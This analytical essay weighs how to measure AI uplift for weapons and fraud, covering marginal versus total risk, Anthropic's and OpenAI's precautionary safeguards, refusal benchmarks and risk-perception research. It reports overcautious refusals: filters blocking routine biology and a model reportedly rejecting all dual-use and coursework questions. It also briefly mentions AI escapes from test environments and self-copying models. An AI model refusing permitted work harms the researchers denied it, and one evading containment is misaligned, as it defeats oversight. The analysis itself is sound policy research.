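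Few researchers have compared people with and without a model in this way. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much language models help people with harmful tasks. Eight concern biological, chemical or other CBRN weapons, one concerns cybersecurity, and none concerns fraud or persuasion. Four do not state how many people took part, and only one made its data public. Two report a statistically significant gain, six report none, and one doesn't say whether its result was significant. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (late 2026) notes that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools.

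Ranking capabilities by measured uplift is difficult because no one can yet compare the measured uplift for biology with a figure for fraud. The six results without a significant gain are also weak evidence of safety, since a small trial can easily miss a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers who find no significant gain to run an equivalence test. The researchers set a limit beforehand, such as a ratio of 1.5, and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger.

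### What a review of biology concluded in 2024

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) applied the marginal standard to the most prominent capability on the lists. It reviewed research on the concerns that chatbots would help people find information and plan an attack, and that specialised biological AI tools would help people design harmful agents.

Peppin and colleagues compared four studies of chatbots. In the most alarming one, students without scientific training questioned several models, but there was no comparison group that used only the internet. Two studies with such a group found no statistically significant gain. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not say whether the gain was significant. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological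 attack compared with internet access alone. They found that the specialised tools were still unreliable and required expert users.

Peppin and colleagues' other argument was about the steps after planning. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge to produce an agent, and must then release it. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They knew of no study linking better information to success at these later steps, and they recommended that researchers analyse the whole process, from planning to release.

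This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in December 2024, although the evidence was thin because the trials were small and three of the four studies involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Peppin and colleagues called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and wrote that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Their conclusion covers models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, and Anthropic has since reported significant gains in written planning with later models. The advice to study the whole chain applies to those later models too.

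### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline can hide a large increase. In the first section's example, five models each multiply the chance of success by 1.4, and together they multiply it by 5.4. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open-weight releases by comparing them with earlier ones.

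Supporters of marginal uplift can reply that the two ratios are useful for different decisions. If the fourth model is already public and its developer cannot recall it, withholding the fifth prevents only the last factor of 1.4. A government deciding how much to spend on DNA screening or vaccines needs the total factor of 5.4. An evaluator should therefore report both, and a regulator could limit the total so that each small step counts toward it. Koessler and colleagues add that such limits should be set in terms of absolute increases in risk, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

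This reply doesn't work if companies choose the baseline that suits them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has had more fatal accidents. By contrast, European transport regulators use the principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

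Critics objected when OpenAI introduced a clause that lets it loosen its safeguards after a less careful rival releases a model (Fortune, 2025). Whether loosening safeguards adds risk depends largely on what people do when a model refuses to help.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year seek help with a weapon. 900 start with OpenAI's model, which blocks 90% of them, and 100 start with a rival's model that blocks nobody. If everyone whom OpenAI blocks moves to the rival, all 1,000 get help with or without OpenAI's safeguards. If nobody moves, 190 people get help. That number would rise to 550 if OpenAI loosened its safeguards to block only half of the people who start with its model, even though OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival.

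The clause, applied honestly, would forbid loosening in the second case, because the overall risk would rise. But OpenAI would have to know how many people switch and judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside. Williams and colleagues point out that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether its own model passed the relevant threshold. They also note that company frameworks don't explain how to make these judgements about a competitor.

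The requirement to stay more protective than the rival gives little long-term security, because the rival can weaken its safeguards again. If several companies have similar clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their safeguards at once. Koessler and colleagues describe a related danger, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. A company can measure its model's marginal uplift over a competitor's without adopting such a clause or weakening its safeguards.

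### Help for weapons and help for everything else

Some defenders of open models argue that AI deserves special treatment only if it helps weapons work more than it helps work in general. Uplift alone is not enough, in their view, because paper and electric light also make many kinds of work easier, including work in weapons laboratories, and nobody bans them for that reason.

This test is too demanding. Governments tolerate paper in weapons laboratories because it is very useful elsewhere and because everyone already has it, so one more sheet adds nothing to what weapons makers can already do. A new model that doubled the productivity of all laboratory work could still make an epidemic more likely, even if it helped weapons makers no more than anyone else. Its benefits would be a reason to accept some of that risk.

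Comparing attack with defence is a better test of whether the risk grows. In the invented epidemic from the first section, AI made each attempt five times as likely to succeed. To cancel that out, AI would have to help defenders cut deaths per outbreak by four-fifths. Equal help to both sides might not achieve that, because an attacker can use a new model on the day of its release, whereas a better vaccine still has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution.

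Kapoor and colleagues include ease of defending as one of their six steps, and CSIS also includes help to defenders among the things to measure. Neither makes risk depend on whether AI helps weapons work more than other work. A release decision must also account for general benefits, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh these against marginal risk.

### Harms that researchers cannot simulate

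Researchers can test phishing safely by sending harmless emails to volunteers, but they have no comparable way to test whether someone could start an epidemic. CSIS notes that safe tests can't fully reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and argues that researchers shouldn't try to reproduce them after recent escapes from test environments. Murray and colleagues observe that loss of control over an AI system has no baseline for measuring uplift, because the danger does not exist without AI. A strict rule of "no special safeguards without measured uplift" would therefore give the least protection against some of the worst outcomes.

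Researchers usually measure a proxy instead, a safe task that resembles the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on features such as complexity, required expertise and materials, and using the ratings to calculate how similar the tasks are. Researchers would trust a proxy only if results on it predicted results on similar tasks well enough, for instance by accounting for more than a quarter of the variation in new data.

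In Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 to the dangerous task has an 88% chance of being valid. But they assumed the parameters for illustration, and with the same parameters a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance. To replace the assumptions with data, researchers would have to measure uplift on real target tasks as well as on proxies. They can't do that for the most dangerous tasks, so they would have to extrapolate from milder ones.

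The present gaps, however, seem to reflect what worried researchers most. The difficulty of testing does not explain them, since eight of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues found are about weapons, where realistic trials are hardest, and none is about fraud, where such trials would be comparatively easy.

People who agree on measuring marginal uplift can still disagree about what to do before anyone has measured it. Kapoor and colleagues advise governments to consider further measures once research has reduced the uncertainty and shown that the marginal risk is significant, which leaves the burden of proof with those who want restrictions. Vaccaro and colleagues think overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, which shifts some of that burden to those who call a model safe. The choice matters most for open weights, because a developer can't recall the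 released copies if a later trial finds a large uplift.

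## The case for exceptional treatment before uplift is shown

Some people would place the burden of proof on the developer, at least for biological weapons. They accept that nobody has shown how much AI helps a person start an epidemic, but want special safeguards anyway. They argue that deaths are spread unevenly across outbreaks, that a mistake may be permanent, and that evidence good enough to prevent it will probably arrive too late.

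### Why rare events dominate

Most outbreaks kill few people, and a very small number kill more than all the others combined. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five people, while Covid-19 killed many millions.

A power law is a common way to describe this. If m is the smallest death toll under consideration, then:

P(deaths > x) = (m ÷ x)^a

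The exponent a sets how quickly larger tolls become rarer. For any a above 1, the worst 1% of events account for a share of 0.01^((a − 1) ÷ a) of all expected deaths. That share is about 5% if a is 3. If a is 1.1, an analyst who ignored the worst 1% of events would miss about 66% of expected deaths.

Experience is a poor guide to such a distribution. Someone who has seen 50 outbreaks has a 60% chance of having seen none of the worst 1%, and in that case would probably underestimate the average.

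Similar reasoning applies to doubt about what AI adds. An analyst might think there is a 90% chance that a model gives no real help, and a 10% chance that it raises the yearly probability of an epidemic with ten million deaths by one percentage point. The model most likely adds nothing, but treating unproven uplift as zero would ignore the 10% chance, which brings the expected toll to 10% × 1% × 10,000,000, or 10,000 deaths a year.

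### Harms that nobody can undo

A contagious pathogen spreads without further effort from the attacker, unlike a scam, which requires deceiving each victim. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a million new ones in the twentieth round of transmission. Stopping the attacker after doctors notice the outbreak would not stop the disease from spreading.

Mistakes about safeguards can also be permanent. A developer can remove unnecessary filters from a model it hosts once a trial clears the model, but it can't recall published weights. The expected cost of leaving a model unguarded is roughly:

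chance that the uplift is real × added deaths a year if it is × years until someone can correct the mistake

In the invented epidemic from the first section, AI added 40,000 deaths a year. If there is a 5% chance that a model gives that much help, hosting it without safeguards for six months leads to 1,000 expected deaths. Publishing its weights leads to 20,000 if better defences take ten years to make the model harmless. The same 5% chance therefore justifies much more caution about publishing the weights than about hosting the model.

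### Evidence that arrives late

Researchers may not carry out a full biological attack as an experiment, so they test safe proxies instead, and even those trials are slow. One laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025, but its results didn't appear until February 2026, when people were using newer models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 three months after its previous leading model, so a trial of that earlier model on the same schedule would have produced results long after Opus 4 was released.

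When a trial's results arrive after a stronger model has succeeded the one tested, a finding that the old model helped novices probably applies to the new one too, but a finding of no help might not. A developer can shorten the delay by testing a model before release and using the results before they are published, but it would have to postpone the release to wait for a full trial.

### What Anthropic knew about Claude Opus 4

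In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never used before. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also required them for any model that Anthropic had not yet determined to be far enough below that threshold, so the burden of proof was on showing that a model was safe.

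Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 required the new protections. It had established that the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers had told it that Opus 4 performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Before it had these results, Anthropic had already planned to activate the protections, because it wanted them ready before it needed them and wanted practice in running them.

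One of the tests was the trial mentioned in the first section, in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average (±13), and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% (±13), a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5, or a difference of 80 percentage points, would create significant additional risk.

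Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side of the line, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That seems right for groups this small. If the margins are standard deviations, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. However, the trial could only clear the model or leave the question open. It could not have reached the upper line, Anthropic's definition of significant additional risk, because with the control group at 25%, even a perfect score would have given a ratio of 4 and a difference of 75 points.

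The other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 at which Anthropic thought ASL-3 was warranted, and 0.72 on another. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well below the 27 that would have caused concern. Everyone in the planning trial made critical errors. Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, quote Anthropic calling its decision "a precautionary and provisional action", and ask whether tests like these measure the real risk at all.

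Anthropic limited the precaution. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. They target long, multi-step assistance rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Vetted organisations can get exemptions. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Theft of the weights would be as irreversible as publishing them, so Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights.

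### What OpenAI knew about ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run software for its user. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is High risk in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company rated the agent High while stating that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

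OpenAI's earlier models had been close to the threshold. Each improvement since then looked minor by itself, but OpenAI believed that a series of them could push a model over it. This reasoning takes into account that small gains can add up to a large one, but it doesn't show how large the total gain was.

The tests gave some support to both sides. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, though all of them beat the average human expert. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier o3 model. These questions had been chosen because o3 usually failed them. Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential to help people who already had laboratory experience.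 They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's errors could delay even semi-experienced people by months. The experts were less confident about uplift to novices, which OpenAI's threshold required, than about uplift to trained people.

Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusals, expert review of suspicious requests and other restrictions. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, confirmed that the company had activated them without definitive evidence, and a colleague said that releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised the decision in its *Risky Business* as a precaution that other developers should copy.

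### How likely is likely enough

A large enough death toll can justify restricting almost anything. If someone imagines a way for an AI cooking assistant to kill all eight billion people and gives it one chance in a million, the expected death toll is 8,000. At one chance in a trillion it is 0.008, and nobody can tell those two probabilities apart. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger gets money by promising an absurdly large reward.

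Supporters of precaution therefore need a minimum standard of plausibility. A reasonable one would require a specific route to the harm, test results showing that models help with steps that now stop most attackers, and a trend that brings the next model closer to enabling the harm. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent arguably met those conditions, and the cookery assistant does not. Deaths in wars are heavy-tailed too, so someone could describe a scenario in which AI propaganda starts a world war. Giving special safeguards to biology but not to propaganda therefore has to be justified by evidence about the route to harm rather than by the size of the possible disaster.

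The argument for precaution depends most on the step from "we can't rule out uplift" to "uplift is likely enough to act on". Heavy tails and irreversibility make a mistake more harmful, and slow trials mean a developer has to decide early, but none of these makes it more likely that a model helps anyone cause harm. The evidence for that likelihood comes from written plans, exam questions and expert opinion. Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't sure how uplift in such tests translates into the real world, and that experts disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is.

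Precaution can be worthwhile even when real uplift is unlikely, depending on how much harm the safeguards do. If real uplift would cause 20,000 additional deaths over six months and the safeguards would cause 200 over the same period, for instance by slowing medical research, the precaution is worthwhile once the chance of real uplift exceeds 1%. If the safeguards would cause 2,000 deaths, the chance has to exceed 10%.

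### What refusals cost biologists

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of AI model and agent software on 61 routine tasks from published biology. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the tasks. Most refusals came from filters that blocked the request before the model could respond. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused another 4%.

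These figures are not rates of wrongful refusal, because many of the tasks involve toxins or pathogens, and Wintermute and colleagues stress that a careful developer might reasonably refuse some of them. The researchers work for biotechnology companies, which would probably benefit from fewer refusals.

More worryingly, the stricter systems were little better at telling hazardous work from routine work. The same systems refused between 1% and 62% of 46 tasks that concealed a real hazard, and nearly all refused routine work more often than hazardous work. Systems that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the filters mostly react to vocabulary. The test was hard on the filters, however, because its writers avoided alarming words and hid the danger in attached data. A novice who needs weeks of coaching might struggle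 to disguise a request this way.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, separated the effect of the subject from the effect of the task. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differed only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous organism, or one that regulators control more strictly or that is itself a toxin. Across 19 models, the share of all requests refused ranged from less than 1% to about 95%. They scored how well each model told the groups apart with a simple index:

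J = share of the riskiest requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the riskiest requests. Weidener and colleagues, who also work for a company in the field, conclude that a high refusal rate is a poor indicator of safety.

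Occasional refusals matter more when an AI agent runs a long piece of research. If each of 20 steps has a 3% chance of a wrongful refusal and one refusal stops the work, 46% of projects fail. Better filters may reduce these failures. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system that refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. But its developers generated those plans from templates, and the result doesn't show how many hazards the system would catch.

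### Whether the precaution stays limited

Anthropic did not promise in 2025 to keep the safeguards narrow or temporary, though doing so would be the obvious reply to biologists. It said only that it might remove the protections, and it was already considering whether to extend the classifiers to some other CBRN threats. The record since then is not encouraging. OpenAI used the same wording about missing evidence when it rated its next major model, GPT-5, as High. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Claude Fable 5 rejects all dual-use biology requests (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), a far broader restriction than the original classifiers imposed. An anonymous biologist complains in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that at its release the model even blocked questions about personal health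 and undergraduate coursework, but gives little evidence.

Anthropic has some reason for the stricter approach. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, in 2026 the company cut off several researchers who had concealed their location and the purpose of their work, though it did not know whether they meant harm. A request for help with a vaccine can look much like a request for help with a weapon, so a filter that checks only the request will sometimes be wrong, whatever its settings. Vetting the person avoids part of that problem, but it excludes students and small laboratories that can't pass the checks.

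A time limit would be firmer if the developer said in advance what result would end the precaution, such as a trial that rules out any ratio above 1.5. The trial would usually finish after a newer model had come out, but the developer could still lift the precaution on the older model for ordinary biology. Anthropic already treats older models as less dangerous. Leong reports that it moved some suspicious accounts to them.

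### Whether open release could save more lives than it costs

None of these limits works for open-weight models, because nobody can vet the users or adjust the filters after release. The case for precaution is therefore strongest for these models, but some people who fear losing control of advanced AI more than they fear bioterrorism still object. They accept that an open model able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause many expected deaths, but think releasing it might save more lives than it takes.

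Outside researchers can retrain an open model and study its internal workings, which may help them learn to control later systems. Wide access also shows the public what AI can do, and governments may then take later dangers more seriously. Since losing control of AI could kill most of humanity, even a slight reduction in that risk is worth a great deal. If release raised the yearly chance of a pandemic with 30 million deaths by 0.3 percentage points, it would add 90,000 expected deaths a year. Open access would offset those deaths if each year of it lowered the chance of eight billion deaths by about 0.001 percentage points.

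This objection has the same weakness as the calculation about the cookery assistant. Nobody can tell whether release would lower the chance of losing control by 0.001 percentage points or raise it by as much. Open models also help people build more powerful AI, and they give hostile governments a system those governments could not have trained themselves. Much safety research can use smaller, less dangerous models. The size of the effect on biological weapons is uncertain, but its direction is much clearer. The objection also does not extend to models that could greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help, because releasing those would add to the danger that openness was supposed to reduce.

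Waiting is easier to reverse than releasing. A developer that withholds the weights can publish them a year later, after a trial or once DNA screening has improved. The delay would prevent a year of outside research, which would be a serious loss if uncontrollable AI systems were close. Developers could make some of that research possible by giving safety researchers deep access to closed models. They could also remove virology from the training data of the models they release, although a determined user could train some of it back in.

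## The case that dread and salience distort the choice

Safeguards that a developer imposes before a danger is proven help only if they target the right harms. Developers and officials can't use a trial to choose those harms in advance, so they rely partly on their own judgments of which disasters are plausible and how bad they would be. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s and found that they depend on much more than probabilities and death tolls. Some critics of current lists of dangerous AI capabilities suspect that biological weapons get more attention than fraud partly because epidemics are more frightening.

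### How psychologists measured dread

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the present risk, acceptable risk and benefit of 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, handguns and nuclear power. The participants generally thought present risks were too high, and their ratings of present risk had little relation to their ratings of benefit.

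They also scored each activity on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether it kills many people at once. Many of these scores rise and fall together. If people who call a hazard catastrophic usually call it fatal and frightening too, one number can stand in for all three scores. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such numbers. With two factors, it fits an equation of this form:

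score of a hazard on a quality ≈ average score for that quality + a × dread + b × unknown

Each hazard has its own values for dread and unknown, and each quality has its own weights, a for dread and b for unknown. "Fatal" has a large a and a small b, while "new" has the reverse. The psychologists named the factors once they had seen which qualities went together.

Paul Slovic summarised a decade of research on how people judge hazards in *Perception of risk* (1987). Two factors emerged across 81 hazards. The dread factor combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The unknown factor covered hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect or poorly understood. Dread was the better predictor of what people wanted done. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, and the more strictly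 they wanted the government to regulate it.

When 15 specialists in risk assessment rated the original 30 activities, their ratings correlated more strongly with estimates of annual deaths (0.92) than the ratings of three groups of non-specialists did (0.50 to 0.62). The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, while the specialists ranked it twentieth. Both groups described it in much the same way, as catastrophic, uncontrollable and dreaded, but the specialists did not count these qualities as risk.

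The 15 specialists' immunity to dread may not extend to the experts who write AI safety frameworks. The specialists were judging things like cars, surgery and smoking, for which they had death statistics, but nobody has such statistics for AI-assisted epidemics.

Salience can mislead people even about harms they don't particularly dread. When psychologists asked Americans how often various causes of death occurred, people thought accidents killed about as many as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. Fatal accidents make the news and are easy to remember, and people tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Psychologists call this habit the availability heuristic.

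### From private fear to public priorities

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. He relied partly on an experiment by the psychologists Rottenstreich and Hsee, whose participants would pay about $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18. Making the outcome 99 times as likely raised the amount they would pay 18-fold for the loss, but by less than half for the shock.

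Probability neglect matters because many countermeasures work by making a harm less likely. In the first section's invented example, screening DNA orders cut the deaths added by AI from 40,000 a year to 4,000. Someone who neglects probability still pictures the same epidemic and may want the same safeguards on the model as before.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein, explains how such fears spread. Someone raises an alarm, and people who know little about the subject treat the alarm as information. Others repeat it because they don't want to seem callous. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall and so easier to believe, which leads to more repetition. Activists, journalists and officials can start this process deliberately, and governments then come under pressure to act whether or not the evidence has changed. Kuran and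 Sunstein thought this had happened at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. They wanted priorities to be set by expert bodies with some protection from public pressure.

A cascade could make lists of dangerous capabilities agree without making them right. Suppose six organisations each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a capability belongs on a list, and that the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. If all six judge independently and say yes, the odds they are right are about 161 to 1. If one judges and the other five copy it, the odds are only 7 to 3. The real lists fall between these two cases, since OpenAI drew on Meta's framework and on legal requirements. Copying alone doesn't prove a cascade, because a company may check another company's reasoning before adopting it.

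*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares the spread of a warning to a signal passing through relay stations, which include scientists, agencies, news media, activists and groups of friends. Each station drops part of the message, strengthens or weakens the rest, and passes it on. The public's response then causes further effects, such as lost sales, new regulations and distrust of similar technologies. The same process can weaken a signal, and the paper gives the public's low interest in smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as examples.

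In one of their cases, public concern influenced an official risk assessment before anyone outside the agency could exaggerate the risk. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were anxious about contaminated food and groundwater, and the agency focused on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. As a result, politicians, journalists and the public heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air. Critics of the AI lists suspect that fraud has been neglected in a similar way.

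### What the public fears about AI

If dread explains the lists, we might expect the public to worry most about the most catastrophic AI scenarios. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public (the abstract gives 1,110) about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

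On average, the public rated the scenarios as riskier than the experts did (34.7 against 19.3) and less beneficial (−5.2 against 15.3). Risk also mattered more to the public's overall verdict. It counted for about half as much as benefit among the public and about a third as much among the experts. Individual scenarios give a less tidy picture:

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
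|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| determines warfare | 39.8 | 23.8 | 72.0 | 66.4 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 55.2 | 24.5 | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |

Both the experts and the public gave criminal misuse the highest risk score of the 71 scenarios, and the experts' score was higher. The public rated the destruction of humanity as a lower risk than AI decisions about hiring. People who judged only by the worst imaginable outcome would not have answered this way.

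The study contains one possible sign of probability neglect. Across the 71 scenarios, ratings of likelihood were almost unrelated to ratings of risk, with a correlation of 0.15 for the public and 0.04 for experts. This may only reflect the wording, since participants may have read "the risk of this development" as how bad it would be if it happened. Brauner and colleagues also did not measure dread, and "criminal misuse" could mean anything from a scam to a bioweapon.

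Campaigners have also found it hard to mobilise people by talking about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argue that people become more concerned when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. They think people avoid dwelling on death and can't relate extinction to their own lives.

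These findings suggest that a harm can be dreadful without being salient. Public panic alone is therefore unlikely to explain the focus on human extinction, but the findings don't rule it out as an explanation for the focus on biological weapons. Anyone who lived through Covid-19 can picture an epidemic far more easily than a rogue AI, and neither survey asked people to compare an AI-assisted epidemic with fraud.

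### What researchers and risk specialists fear

Experts' fears may matter more than the public's, because developers and officials listen to experts more than to opinion polls. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers who had published papers on AI. The survey received 4,260 usable responses from 92 countries in June and July 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. It included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 written answers into up to three categories each.

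Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably permanent. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the prominence of existential risk in public debate does not reflect what most researchers worry about. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, cautions that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because more people worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% of answers and advanced AI for 2.0%, so together with existential risk they cover at most 9.4%.

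An earlier survey seems to contradict this, but it asked a different kind of question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers gave a catastrophic outcome a probability above 10%. AI Impacts named the catastrophe and asked for a probability, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues let people name whatever came to mind, which is close to a measure of salience. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, because it is happening now. Neither survey estimated expected harm, and O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they could forecast such events.

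The wording of the question also affects answers about crime. Only 0.9% of the written answers mentioned fraud, but when O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms to choose from, cybercrime was among the top three. The British public had chosen the same top three in an earlier survey. So a harm can be missing from people's first thoughts and still seem serious when they see it on a list. Karanam reports that few of the answers about malicious use described a specific misuse, so they can't show whether researchers fear pathogens more than scams.

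*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Learning about the subject may correct complacency, or hearing the same vivid scenarios repeatedly may make them seem more likely. People who are already worried may also be more inclined to study the subject. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

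*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came closest to asking experts for a ranking by harm. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists in AI risk assessed 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. For each risk they knew about, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

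The experts estimated a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm if no new safeguards were introduced. Only "dangerous capabilities", an overlapping category, ranked higher, at 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to name the three risks that concerned them most. Experts named weapons and cyberattacks most often; 26.8% of them did so, about twice the 12.5% expected if they had chosen at random.

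The two rankings sometimes differed. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain such gaps, though the experts may also have worried about harms that the severity scale did not measure. If salience was responsible, it raised concern about an ordinary harm rather than a dreaded one.

There was no such gap for weapons and cyberattacks, but dread could still have biased the experts by raising both ratings. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to imagine how security harms become catastrophic than how gradual social changes do. They also note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. If those risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe within five years would be at least 85%.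 Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures, since the risks are probably linked, but the high numbers across so many categories make it doubtful that the scale measured probability well. The study also put biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons into one category, so it can't show which of them the experts feared.

### Whether catastrophic warnings displace other concerns

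Dread could also distort priorities by drawing attention away from harms that are already happening. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to discuss, but this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were or how much impact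 they would have.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and in the first experiment that concern rose by 0.18. In the third experiment, every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

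In the second experiment, however, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested, the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (P = 0.051). The drop was probably due to chance, since the larger third experiment found a small, non-significant change in the opposite direction.

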